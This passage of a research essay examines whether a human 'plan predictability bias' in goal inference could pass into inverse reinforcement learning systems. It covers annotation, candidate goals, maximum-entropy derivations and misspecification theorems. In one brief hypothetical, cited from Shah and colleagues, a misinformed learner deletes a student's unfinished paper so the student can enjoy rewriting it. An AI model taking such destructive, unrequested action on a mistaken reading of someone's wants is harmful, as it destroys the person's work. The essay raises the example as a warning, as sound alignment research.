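Zhi-Xuan and colleagues excluded 139 of the 800 responses because the participant had added guesses but never removed any, which they took as a failure to follow the instructions. Some of these people may not have noticed that their earlier guesses no longer made sense, so excluding them may make participants look better at dropping guesses than they were.

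The garden-path errors fit two explanations. People may guess a word that completes the current tower because it comes to mind easily, or because it needs few further moves. People drop "pink" once the "p" is covered, but someone who favours short remaining plans would also find "pink" less attractive then, because covering the "p" adds a move to the plan. Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing a common and a rare word that need the same number of further moves. People should guess the common word first if familiarity matters, and should have no preference if they care only about the remaining moves.

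The Block Words model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues nevertheless supports part of Nakahashi and Yamada's account. In both models, an agent's actions bring certain possibilities to the observer's mind. In the plan predictability model, the observer then continues to favor those possibilities more than is warranted. In the Block Words model, the observer judges each possibility by how well it explains the actions and corrects for how easily it came to mind, so errors arise mainly because the observer never thought of a better possibility.

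### Saving effort on other people's beliefs

People seem to save effort when inferring beliefs as well as goals. In experiments on what they call "belief neglect", Nasvytis and colleagues found that participants ignored another agent's beliefs when they could predict its behaviour without knowing them. Participants appeared to do this by default, and took beliefs into account only after training on a task that required it.

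Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, suggest why such neglect might be sensible. They used a formal model to look for strategies that predict others well with little mental effort. The best strategy was often to track which facts another agent also knows, without representing its beliefs separately. Simulated agents that used this strategy tended to make mistakes in the same situations as young children and non-human primates.

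Beliefs play no part in the two-door puzzle, so neither study tests the plan predictability bias. But the studies suggest how such a bias might behave if people use it to save effort. People should rely on it when it works well enough for the task and abandon it when it stops working. Practice on puzzles where the answer depends on the route not taken should then weaken the bias, whereas a fixed preference for predictable plans should survive the practice. This prediction has not yet been tested.

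### Telling the explanations apart

Several tendencies could make an observer favour the wrong goal, or appear to favour it. For each one, the table gives the prediction if the agent passes up a better route to a certain goal, and the most relevant result.

| Tendency | Before the agent moves | After it passes up a better route to a goal | Most relevant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring plans with few steps left | Strongly favours the nearest goal | The better route makes no difference | Contradicted by the mazes with a gap |
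| Preferring plans with few competitors | Favours the goal with fewest good routes | The goal loses too much probability | No sign of it on the Sokoban maps with one or two good routes |
| Expecting easy goals | Mildly favours the easier goal | The goal loses as much as it should | Supported by Sokoban answers before any action |
| Expecting short-sighted agents | No preference | The goal loses little if the better route was hard to find | Supported by the red gem and by Sokoban |
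| Considering only goals that come to mind | Favours familiar goals | The goal loses as much as it should, if the observer has thought of another | Supported by Block Words |

Expecting easy goals and expecting short-sighted agents could together produce answers much like those in the 2018 experiment. In an earlier example, goal A was 7 steps from the start and goal B was 10, and the agent had wasted one step if it wanted A and none if it wanted B. The Sokoban prior gives A a probability of 0.56 before the agent moves. The wasted step lowers this to 0.43 if the observer assumes a fairly careful agent (β = 0.5), which makes B the better guess, but only to 0.53 if the observer assumes a careless one (β = 0.1). The observer who assumes a careless agent therefore still favours the nearer goal, while applying Bayes' rule correctly. This calculation only shows that the explanation is possible,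 because nobody has fitted it to the 2018 ratings.

Participants may have given those ratings because they failed to think of some plans. They can't have failed to think of the goals, because all four products were on the screen. Someone who overlooked the best way to make a product would not realise that the agent had passed it up, and would then judge the product too likely. Researchers could test this by drawing the best route from the start to each product. People who had overlooked a route should then change their answers, while people who prefer plans with few steps left should not.

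The experiment with a gap in the maze would also be worth repeating on more complicated maps. Researchers could keep the agent's path the same, open a shortcut to one goal and measure how much less likely people then think that goal is. If Nakahashi and Yamada are right about complexity, the shortcut should affect observers' judgments less as the number of other routes grows, even when it would save the agent the same number of steps.

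## How an observer's bias could reach a learning system

Suppose that the plan predictability bias is real, at least in complicated scenes. A machine that learns rewards from behaviour would not automatically inherit it. The argument that it would has three premises:

1. People's judgments about goals lean towards goals whose plans are easy to foresee.
2. The learner's estimate of the reward depends on such judgments.
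3. Nothing between the judgments and the estimate corrects the lean.

If all three premises are true, the estimated reward will be biased as well. The first rests on a single experiment whose result has other possible explanations. The second is false for standard IRL.

An IRL algorithm makes its own inference from a record of states and actions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, note that existing algorithms typically assume an optimal or Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. The Boltzmann formula accounts for the agent's alternatives, which a biased observer ignores. In the earlier example, the agent passed up a shorter route to goal A. A biased bystander would still favour A, but an algorithm with the same record and equal priors would favour B, whatever the bystander thought.

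The second premise can be true only if human judgments about goals enter the training data, the learner's model or the choice among its results. This leaves aside demonstrators who change their behaviour because someone is watching.

### Naming the goal of recorded behaviour

An observer's bias could reach a learning system most directly through people's descriptions of what a recording shows. Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, trained a simulated robot to follow instructions such as opening a drawer. People first steered the robot by remote control, playing with whatever was on the table without an assigned task. Software cut the recordings into clips of one or two seconds and treated the last frame of each clip as its goal. For less than 1% of the data, untrained annotators also watched a clip and wrote the instruction they would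 give to get the robot from the first frame to the last.

These instructions became training data, but the bias had little opportunity to affect them. The annotators could see how each clip ended, so they did not have to predict a plan, and they described the outcome instead of guessing what the operator wanted. If an operator pushed a block aside to reach a button and the clip ended too early to show the button being reached, "push the block aside" would be a correct label even though the operator was trying to reach the button. Lynch and Sermanet also did not infer a reward. They used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy the recorded actions.

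Vision-language models, which take in images and write text, can now do the labelling. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used one to relabel a robot's failed attempts. In one example, the robot was told to put a green container in a bowl but put a roll of tape there instead. The model relabelled the attempt as "put the tape in the bowl", and the robot learned from it as a success. The model could output "Nothing" if the robot had only moved about. In a separate step, it scored every attempt in the group under the new label as 1 for success, 0 for failure or 0.5 for uncertain. A real robot trained this way went from 0% to 56% success on the original task within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for the same training without relabelling.

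The robot's learning clearly depended on the labels. In a simulated task of closing a microwave, Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions among groups of attempts, leaving everything else unchanged, and success fell from 94% to 0%. Shuffling is a much cruder fault than a mild preference for predictable goals, so we can't estimate from this result how much harm such a preference would do. Xu and colleagues also told the labelling model to describe only what the robot had visibly done, so it could label an attempt that moved the green container towards the bowl as moving the container, without guessing where the container was going.

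Labels for intentions would be more vulnerable. A company might film people cooking, stop each film halfway, ask annotators what the cook is making, and then fit a reward function to all the films with the same label. The annotators would be judging unfinished plans with many possible continuations, and Nakahashi and Yamada expect the bias in that situation. If the annotators named goal A because little of its plan was left, the learner would fit a reward that made an inefficient route to A worthwhile. This is conjecture, because neither Lynch and Sermanet nor Xu and colleagues tested whether their labels were biased towards predictable goals.

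### Choosing the candidates and checking the answer

A learner can also depend on human judgment before it observes any behaviour, because someone has to decide which goals it will consider. According to *Who Knows What* (2026), two systems that combine inverse planning with language models, BIP-ALM and LIMP, assume that people in household scenes have goals and beliefs about where objects are. Because of this assumption, neither could conclude that someone opened the fridge to cool down. A third system, AutoToM, selects the relevant variables itself.

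Leaving out a candidate goal distorts the result even if the rest of the calculation is correct. If the correct probabilities of three goals are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a learner that never considers the third will give the others 0.4 and 0.6. The effect would resemble the plan predictability bias if designers tended to leave out goals whose plans they found hard to imagine. It is well documented that designers limit the candidate goals, but there is no evidence that they limit them in this way.

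People also judge whether an inferred reward looks right. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. They ask whether we should infer that the student prefers to lose sleep in pursuit of a deadline they then miss, and answer "Of course not." Their objection is sensible, because people often underestimate how long a task will take, but they are also using their own sense of what people want to reject an inferred reward. Such judgments matter most when several rewards fit the behaviour equally well, because the reviewer's preference then decides which one is kept.

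A more systematic version of this check compares a program's answers with people's. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025), Ying, Truong and colleagues built a system in which a language model lists the possible goals and an inverse planner calculates their probabilities. In some of their tasks, which resemble the puzzle with two doors, a player in a maze has to collect coloured keys to reach one of several gems. In one version, each door needs two keys. They scored the system by how closely its answers matched those of human participants, on the grounds that this kind of reasoning has no "ground-truth" answer.

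That is the right test for a model of human judgment, but a learner meant to find out what the agent wants needs a different one. If people are biased, a program that shares their bias will score higher on the first test than one that reasons correctly. A developer who had used the 2018 experiment's ratings to choose between its two models would have picked the plan predictability model and built the bias into the learner. No one has reported doing this with an IRL system.

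### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

Researchers have a theoretical reason to rely on human judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that doesn't know how rational a person is. The learner has to infer both the person's reward function and their "planner", whatever turns the reward into behaviour. Many pairs of planner and reward produce exactly the same behaviour. The table gives five explanations for why a robot walks to the green door.

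| What the robot wants | How it chooses its actions |
|---|---|
| The green door | It plans well |
| To stay away from the green door | It plans as badly as possible |
| Nothing | It would behave this way whatever it wanted |
| To take exactly the steps it takes | It takes the most rewarding step at each moment |
| To avoid exactly those steps | It takes the least rewarding step at each moment |

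Any reward function can explain any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observations would not help. In this respect the problem is worse than the ordinary ambiguity of IRL, which a learner can partly resolve by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments.

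When several explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward generates the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The last three explanations in the table add only a few lines to that description, so they are among the simplest possible. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the sign of the reward and makes the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives.

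These proofs assume a programming language in which such operations are short. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest, but they would be building the answer into the language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not generally solve the problem either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to include many details about human error, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also depend on who judges what is reasonable, because ideas about rationality vary between cultures and even within one person.

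A learner therefore needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Standard IRL already makes one when it assumes Boltzmann rationality, but a learner still needs a source of better ones.

### People's judgments as the standard

People seem to have suitable assumptions already. They constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. *Normative assumptions: regret* adds that these judgments often seem to help people predict behaviour.

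Armstrong (2019) goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, arguing that "this person has these preferences" is an interpretation, not a fact about the world, and that it feels like a fact only because people instinctively interpret one another in much the same way. An AI might predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational. To separate preferences from mistakes as people do, it would need something like the human capacity for empathy.

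A commenter called Veedrac objected that people really do prefer a happy life to one of agony, and compared preferences to temperature, which is real even though its scale is arbitrary. Armstrong replied that preferences exist in a subjective sense, which is enough for the purpose, but that an outside observer would have no reason to attribute any particular set of them to people.

If people's shared judgments define what someone wants, the plan predictability bias becomes part of the definition. Suppose everyone who watches the robot says it wants the orange door. Under this standard, a learner that answered green would count as wrong, even if it had compared the routes well. Agreement among observers doesn't rule out the bias, because a bias that everyone shares also produces agreement.

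Successful predictions are better evidence of accuracy. A person who expects the robot to go to the orange door will notice when it goes through the green one, and frequent surprises might teach people to judge more carefully. But this correction works only if they see how the plan ends, which they don't if the plan is interrupted or they are rating a film that stops halfway.

Designers could have the learner assume, as people do, that the robot plans sensibly, but compare the routes itself to avoid copying people's mistakes. A person who answers orange, then sees the shorter route to the orange parts and changes their answer to green, has treated the first answer as a mistake by their own standards. But if people saw the shorter route, still believed that the robot planned well and still answered orange, designers would have to decide whether to accept a judgment that conflicts with people's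 own assumptions.

Armstrong's research agenda does not depend on bystanders in this way. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of IRL in which the AI does most of the inference and people supply the right assumptions. A related post, *“Normative assumptions” need not be complex*, proposes extracting preferences from a person's internal models, meaning how they represent the world and evaluate what might happen in it.

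Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the advantage with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but the calculation behind it differs. A learner that could read the calculation would not need a bystander's opinion, though it would have to know what the parts of the calculation meant. Reading such a calculation from a human brain is still only a research proposal.

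### Measuring an observer's errors

The third premise may be easier to defeat than the first two, because researchers can measure an observer's errors more easily than a demonstrator's. To find out whether a demonstrator plans badly, they need to know what the person wants. They can offer a reward for reaching a certain goal, but the person may also want to finish quickly or try something new. An experimenter who studies observers can program the agent they watch, and so knows exactly what its goal is and how it plans. Nakahashi and Yamada, however, compared people's ratings with two models but did not score the ratings against the agent's true goal.

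A single wrong answer would not reveal a bias, since an ambiguous path can mislead even a good observer. The experimenter would need many paths, with goals drawn at random, to measure how often each answer is right. A learner could then treat a person's label as evidence with a known error rate. Suppose half the robots are heading for the orange door and half for the green, and annotators call the goal orange for 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. An orange label would then be right 60% of the time, and a green label 80%.

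| Annotator's label | Probability of orange | Probability of green |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Green | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The learner should therefore treat an orange label as weak evidence. Asking more people and taking the majority label would reduce random mistakes, but it would reinforce an error that most people make. If each annotator independently mislabels a certain green robot with probability 0.6, a majority of 25 annotators will mislabel it about 85% of the time.

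The error rates would have to come from scenes like those the learner will encounter, because the bias may depend on how complicated a scene is. Real people may also lack the definite goals that programmed agents have. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that reward functions can represent human preferences, and argues that people partly construct their preferences and hold values that can't be measured on one scale. If so, an experimenter can score observers only in the laboratory, where the agent has a definite goal.

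Shah and colleagues tested a similar method on demonstrators in 2019. They trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator plans, rather than assuming a particular bias, and then used the network to infer rewards. The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents in small grid mazes. Some planned optimally, while others looked only a short way ahead, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged risks. Half of the 12 agents also chose their actions with Boltzmann noise. The table gives the reward an optimal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the most it could have collected.

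| How the learner models the demonstrator | Average of all 12 | Optimal | Optimal with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network trained to plan with Boltzmann noise | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network that starts as optimal, then adapts | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Exact planning calculation | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

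Learning how the demonstrator plans worked better on average than assuming the wrong kind of planning. But without the optimal starting point, the network in the fourth row scored only 2.6, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

An exact calculation scored 98.1 with the optimal demonstrator, so Shah and colleagues concluded that the inaccuracy of neural planners outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. This seems too pessimistic for noisy demonstrators, because the exact calculation did badly with most of them and averaged lower than either learning method.

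They recommended a middle way between assuming a bias and learning everything from data. Some later work fits that description, such as the 2026 study on identifying informative environments, mentioned earlier, which assumes a certain kind of limited planner and estimates only its parameters.

The experiment involved no human demonstrators or observers, so it is not evidence about the plan predictability bias. But its third method could be adapted to observers. Researchers could show people the paths of agents with known goals, ask them to guess each goal, and train a model to predict their guesses. They could then use that model to interpret people's labels for agents whose goals are unknown. The method would be convenient to apply to observers because a computer can generate any number of paths with known goals.

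### Language models as observers

If a language model takes over the labelling, it might share the bias because it absorbed human habits of interpretation from its training text, or it might avoid the bias by comparing more plans than a person can keep in mind. Several studies have tested language models on related tasks, but none has tested for the plan predictability bias.

The closest study is *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, by Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026). They gave four models standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, with an average of about 14 possible goals each. They showed the models some of an agent's actions and asked for the most likely goal or goals. An answer counted as correct if it included the true goal. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, along with the results of a conventional program that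 looks for "landmarks", actions that any plan for a goal must include.

| Share of actions seen | Landmark program | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 67 | 47 | 44 | 3 |
| 50% | 69 | 77 | 45 | 36 | 7 |
| 100% | 99 | 97 | 79 | 45 | 25 |

GPT-OSS did best with few observations partly because it named an average of 4.9 possible goals, compared with 1.3 for the landmark program. GPT-4o did no better when given every action than when given a tenth of them. Gusmão and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on general knowledge about which goals are likely, which is closer to favouring familiar goals than to favouring goals with predictable plans.

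Neither the accuracy figures nor the comparison with the landmark program can reveal the bias. The program ranks goals by the share of their landmarks that the agent has passed, so a goal with three of its four landmarks complete ranks above one with five of ten. Like a biased observer, it does not account for better routes that the agent passed up. It would be more useful to check whether the goals that the models wrongly chose had shorter or more predictable remaining plans than the true ones.

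Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, gave 20 situations to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and asked whether a human observer would find a robot's behaviour predictable, legible, explicable or deliberately ambiguous. The models did well at first, but their answers became unreliable when the researchers added irrelevant or contradictory information. The study did not test whether these older models would attribute a goal because its plan was predictable.

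Other studies combine language models with inverse planning. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), one such combination inferred what someone was looking for in an apartment more accurately overall than GPT-4 alone. Ying and colleagues found that their system matched human judgments much less closely when a language model, rather than the inverse planner, estimated the final probabilities. Language models that reason differently from people may also have different biases.

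The symmetrical grids proposed earlier for human participants would provide a direct test. The agent's first moves there favour neither product, so a language model that consistently preferred the one with less work left, or the one with fewer ways to finish, would have the corresponding bias. Researchers would have to vary the order in which they listed the products, because Gusmão and colleagues found that an option's position could affect the models' answers. They would also need to give people the same grids, since a preference in the model alone would not show that it had picked up a human bias.

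## What the bias would do to an inferred reward function

If a learner has the plan predictability bias, either because its designers built it in or because it copied people's labels, the two errors derived earlier for goals could also affect the rewards it infers. It might ignore what the demonstrator could have done instead, or it might count a plan's probability twice. The bridge and two-path examples below are new derivations from published definitions and have not been tested.

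### Crediting what could not be avoided

The effect of ignoring the alternatives is easiest to see in maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed to model how taxi drivers choose their routes. Their learner describes a route by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and gives each feature a weight. A route's reward is the sum of its feature counts, each multiplied by its weight, and

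P(route) = exp(reward of the route) / Σ exp(reward of each available route)

This is the Boltzmann formula applied to whole routes, with β absorbed into the weights. The learner looks for the weights that make the demonstrated routes most probable. It starts with a guess and improves it step by step:

change in a feature's weight ∝ demonstrated count − predicted count

The predicted count, which comes from the normaliser, is how often the feature would occur if the current weights were right. Raising the weight of motorways makes the demonstrated routes more rewarding, but it does the same for every other route that uses a motorway, so it improves the fit only if the demonstrator used motorways more than predicted. If we drop the normaliser, we no longer subtract the predicted count, and each weight grows in proportion to the demonstrated count.

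In a hypothetical town, every route to work crosses a bridge and half pass a park. The routes are otherwise alike, and the demonstrator always avoids the park. Both learners start with weights of zero.

| | Bridge | Park |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated count per trip | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted count per trip | 1 | 0.5 |
| Standard update | 0 | −0.5 |
| Update without the normaliser | +1 | 0 |

The biased learner infers that the demonstrator likes the bridge, even though nobody could avoid it, and fails to infer that the demonstrator prefers to avoid the park. Suppose both learners make ten such updates and then plan trips in a second town, where half the routes cross a bridge and half pass a park, and whether a route does one is independent of whether it does the other.

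| | Standard learner | Biased learner |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of bridges | 0 | 10 |
| Weight of parks | −2.26 | 0 |
| Probability of crossing the bridge | 0.50 | Over 0.99 |
| Probability of passing the park | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The biased learner would drive a passenger across the bridge on nearly every trip and past the park on half of them. The standard learner hasn't learned anything about bridges either. Its weight on them is still zero because it started there. It couldn't tell from any number of trips in the first town whether the demonstrator loves bridges or fears them.

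The biased learner can't learn a dislike, because feature counts are never negative. If one trip in ten had passed the park, the standard weight would settle at about −2.20, the value at which the learner predicts one trip in ten. The biased learner would instead add 0.1 to the weight of parks at every update and infer that the demonstrator likes them. If minutes of travel were a feature, it would infer that commuters like spending time travelling. A designer could prevent this by allowing only weights of zero or below, but then the learner would fit the data best by setting the weight of everything the demonstrator encountered to zero, and it would learn nothing about what the demonstrator avoided.

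Nakahashi and Yamada's own model avoids these extremes because the penalty for each step is fixed in advance and only the goal is unknown. In their setting, the same omission produces the preference for nearby goals.

IRL has a known danger of mistaking something a person has to do for something they enjoy, though this can have causes other than the bias. Shah and colleagues imagine a learner that attributes their student's missed deadline to a weakness for short-term rewards. It might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the unfinished paper so that the student can have the "joy" of writing it again.

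A learner that copies the bias from labels may compare routes correctly, but some of its recordings are labelled with the wrong goal. Suppose people walking to the library avoid the park, people walking to the station go through it, and 30% of the unfinished walks that annotators labelled "library" were really walks to the station. The demonstrated count for the park is then 0.3 instead of 0, and the first standard update is −0.2 instead of −0.5. The learner still gets the direction right but underestimates how much library-goers dislike the park.

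### Taking indifference for preference

Counting a plan's probability twice causes errors in the inferred reward function when the demonstrator has no preference between plans. Suppose a demonstrator has two equally good paths to work and takes the left one three times. An indifferent person would do this with probability 1/8, while someone who always goes left would do it with probability 1.

| Prior probability of "always left" | After three trips, by Bayes' rule | After three trips, with double counting |
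|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The double-counting learner is as confident as a correct one would be after six trips. With equal priors this hardly matters, since both learners already favour "always left". It matters more if strict habits are rare. If "always left" has a prior of 0.1, the correct learner still rates indifference as slightly more likely, while the biased one is fairly confident that there is a preference.

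The difference could change what a machine does. Suppose road works make the left path worse by 6 units of reward, and going left is worth 10 units to someone who insists on it. A driverless car should then go left only if the probability of "always left" is above 0.6. In the second row of the table, the correct learner would switch to the right-hand path, while the biased one would still go left through the road works.

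### Algorithms with a similar lean

Some well-regarded algorithms also favour rewards that leave the agent little choice. The best known, from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, picks the reward that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. In the form that Ruiz-Serra and Harré give, the learner subtracts the value of the best other action from the value of the observed action in each state, adds up these margins, and then subtracts a penalty for the total size of the rewards. This algorithm led to a family of "maximum-margin" methods.

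When the demonstrator's policy is to go left, this algorithm does not account for the possibility that the demonstrator is indifferent between the two paths. Equal rewards for the paths give a margin of zero. With a light penalty, the algorithm gives the left path the highest permitted reward and the right path the lowest. With a heavy penalty, it sets both rewards to zero. The behaviour doesn't favour either answer, so the result depends on the designer's choice of penalty.

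The algorithm stops resembling the plan predictability bias when every route crosses the bridge. A margin is the difference in value between the observed behaviour and an alternative, and without discounting, rewarding the bridge adds the same amount to both values. This can't widen the margin and incurs the penalty, so the bridge's reward stays at zero. The algorithm also uses the margin only to choose among rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal, whereas a learner with the bias may reject a goal that explains the behaviour better in favour of one whose plan is easier to predict.

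Maximum entropy, by contrast, selects the probability distribution over routes that reproduces the demonstrated feature counts and is, in the words of Ziebart and colleagues, "no more committed to any particular path than this constraint requires". Routes with equal rewards get equal probabilities. But this neutrality depends on the features. If "left" is a feature and the demonstrator went left on three trips out of three, matching the count requires going left with probability 1, and the weight on "left" grows without limit. As a remedy, Ziebart and colleagues point to penalising large weights more heavily when the counts are uncertain.

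"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also criticises an older way of normalising probabilities, which has a fault that closely resembles a preference for predictable plans. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. At the first junction, one road goes straight to B and the other later splits in two. If the agent chooses by the Boltzmann formula at each junction, as in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL, the unbranched route gets a probability of 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each. The probabilities can differ on the way back from B to A. The maximum entropy model assigns probabilities to whole routes, so each gets 1/3.

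A learner that normalises at each junction underestimates the reward of the unbranched route. If an indifferent demonstrator uses each route a third of the time, the learner sees the unbranched route less often than it expected and infers that this route's reward is lower than the others' by ln 2, or about 0.69. This calculation is also new. With a proper normaliser, a learner that expects predictable plans can therefore infer a preference against them.

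On real roads, the methods differed modestly. Ziebart and colleagues used records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and tested the methods on 7,403 trips held back from training. Each method predicted a trip's route from its start and destination.

| Method | Average share of the distance predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% |
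| Choice at each junction | 77.3% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% |

To save time, they normalised over a fixed set of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones. A learner can evidently drop most of the alternatives and still predict well, provided it keeps enough of them to normalise over. Nobody asked the drivers what they wanted, so the test could not show whether the weights matched their preferences.

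A more recent method also treats consistency as a sign of what matters. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from the observation that features a person deliberately optimises vary little between demonstrations, while features the demonstrations leave unclear vary widely. Their robot explains in words which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations of them. This recovered rewards significantly better than asking at random. But neither the number of bridges in the first town nor the path in the three trips to the left varied. A robot that looked only at variation, without checking which routes were available, would treat both as understood and would not ask about them.

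### What small errors about people do

Researchers have studied in some depth what happens when a learner has the wrong model of a demonstrator, but they disagree about how worried to be.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are fairly optimistic. They prove that, under certain conditions,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

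The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply an action's probability falls as the reward moves away from the value that best explains the action. The main condition is that c is positive, which roughly means that increasing a reward never reverses its own effect. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should not make them choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues think this condition is natural for many kinds of behaviour, though they give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

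Their experiments agreed with the theorem. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping into lava, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the error in the learner's model of the demonstrator. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and trained a program to imitate them. As the learner's model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the inferred reward became more accurate. These results are encouraging, but in every experiment the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, which limits the ways the inferred reward could be wrong.

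The same paper also proves a much more pessimistic result for continuous actions. For any data and any assumed model, a demonstrator can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still produce a squared error more than half as large as the maximum possible. Hong and colleagues construct this demonstrator by changing its behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

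Skalse and Abate (2024) are less optimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They prove that in any model where behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality, a small change in the observed behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. A small mistake about how actions change the world can also cause a large error. They object that the condition on c is "rather opaque" and that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real data seldom provide.

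Much of the disagreement comes from how the two papers measure error. With β = 1, a person who values the left path 0.01 more than the right goes left with probability 0.5025, and a person who values it 0.01 less goes left with probability 0.4975. A learner could easily confuse the two. Hong and colleagues would count this as a tiny error, because the numbers are close. Skalse and Abate compare how the two rewards rank possible ways of behaving. Here the rankings are opposite, so the error is as large as it can be. The first measure seems more sensible for someone choosing a path to work. The second is safer if a powerful optimiser will later maximise the reward in a setting where small differences add up.

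Some errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will still infer a reward with the right optimal behaviour, as long as the person's best actions are also their most likely ones. The inferred reward will rank all behaviours correctly only if the learner is wrong about nothing except β. A learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error. As with the ambiguity discussed earlier, these guarantees do not hold in every new environment.

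More data does not correct a wrong model. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the task, so that a nearby reward explains the expert's behaviour better than the true one. The learner infers the nearby reward, and "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias".

Experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that a learner's assumptions about how a person plans can matter more than the person's irrationality. When the learner knew how simulated people planned, the amount it could learn about their rewards varied somewhat with their type of irrationality. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed its inferences far more than any of these differences. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward without noticing a distant one, and a learner that assumes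 Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

### Whether these results cover a biased learner

The theorems of Hong and colleagues and of Skalse and Abate both assume that the learner has a model that gives the probability of each action under each possible reward. The learner chooses the reward whose predictions fit the observed behaviour. The model may be wrong, but the learner uses it correctly.

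A learner that drops the normaliser does the reverse. Even if the commuter in the first town is perfectly Boltzmann-rational and the learner knows it, the learner's scores don't add up to 1 over the available routes. They therefore aren't probabilities, and the divergence in Hong and colleagues' bound has no meaning for them. Skalse and Abate assume that the learner settles on a reward that reproduces the behaviour, but this learner doesn't, because its weights predict that half the trips will pass the park. So neither the reassuring results nor the alarming ones apply directly. Work that relaxes the assumptions about the demonstrator doesn't apply directly either, including *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which deals with people who are still learning what to do.

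The most closely related published work is Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, which studies what happens when the learner is wrong about which options the person had. For example, if a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper ones, a robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packets. Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grid worlds with lava. They measured regret, which is how much less true reward the robot got than it would have if it had known the person's options.

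The median regret was zero in every class of error, because the robot usually ended up with the same plan despite the error. The robot tended to be overconfident when its list left out options the person had but kept the best one, and underconfident when the list added options the person lacked. The mean regret was between −0.04 and 0.23 in four of the five classes, but 2.06 in the fifth, with a maximum of 24.7. In that fifth class, the robot's list included an excellent path that the person didn't have and left out some of the bad ones that they did. The person took the least bad path available, which was the worst on the robot's list, so the robot inferred that they preferred long paths through lava.

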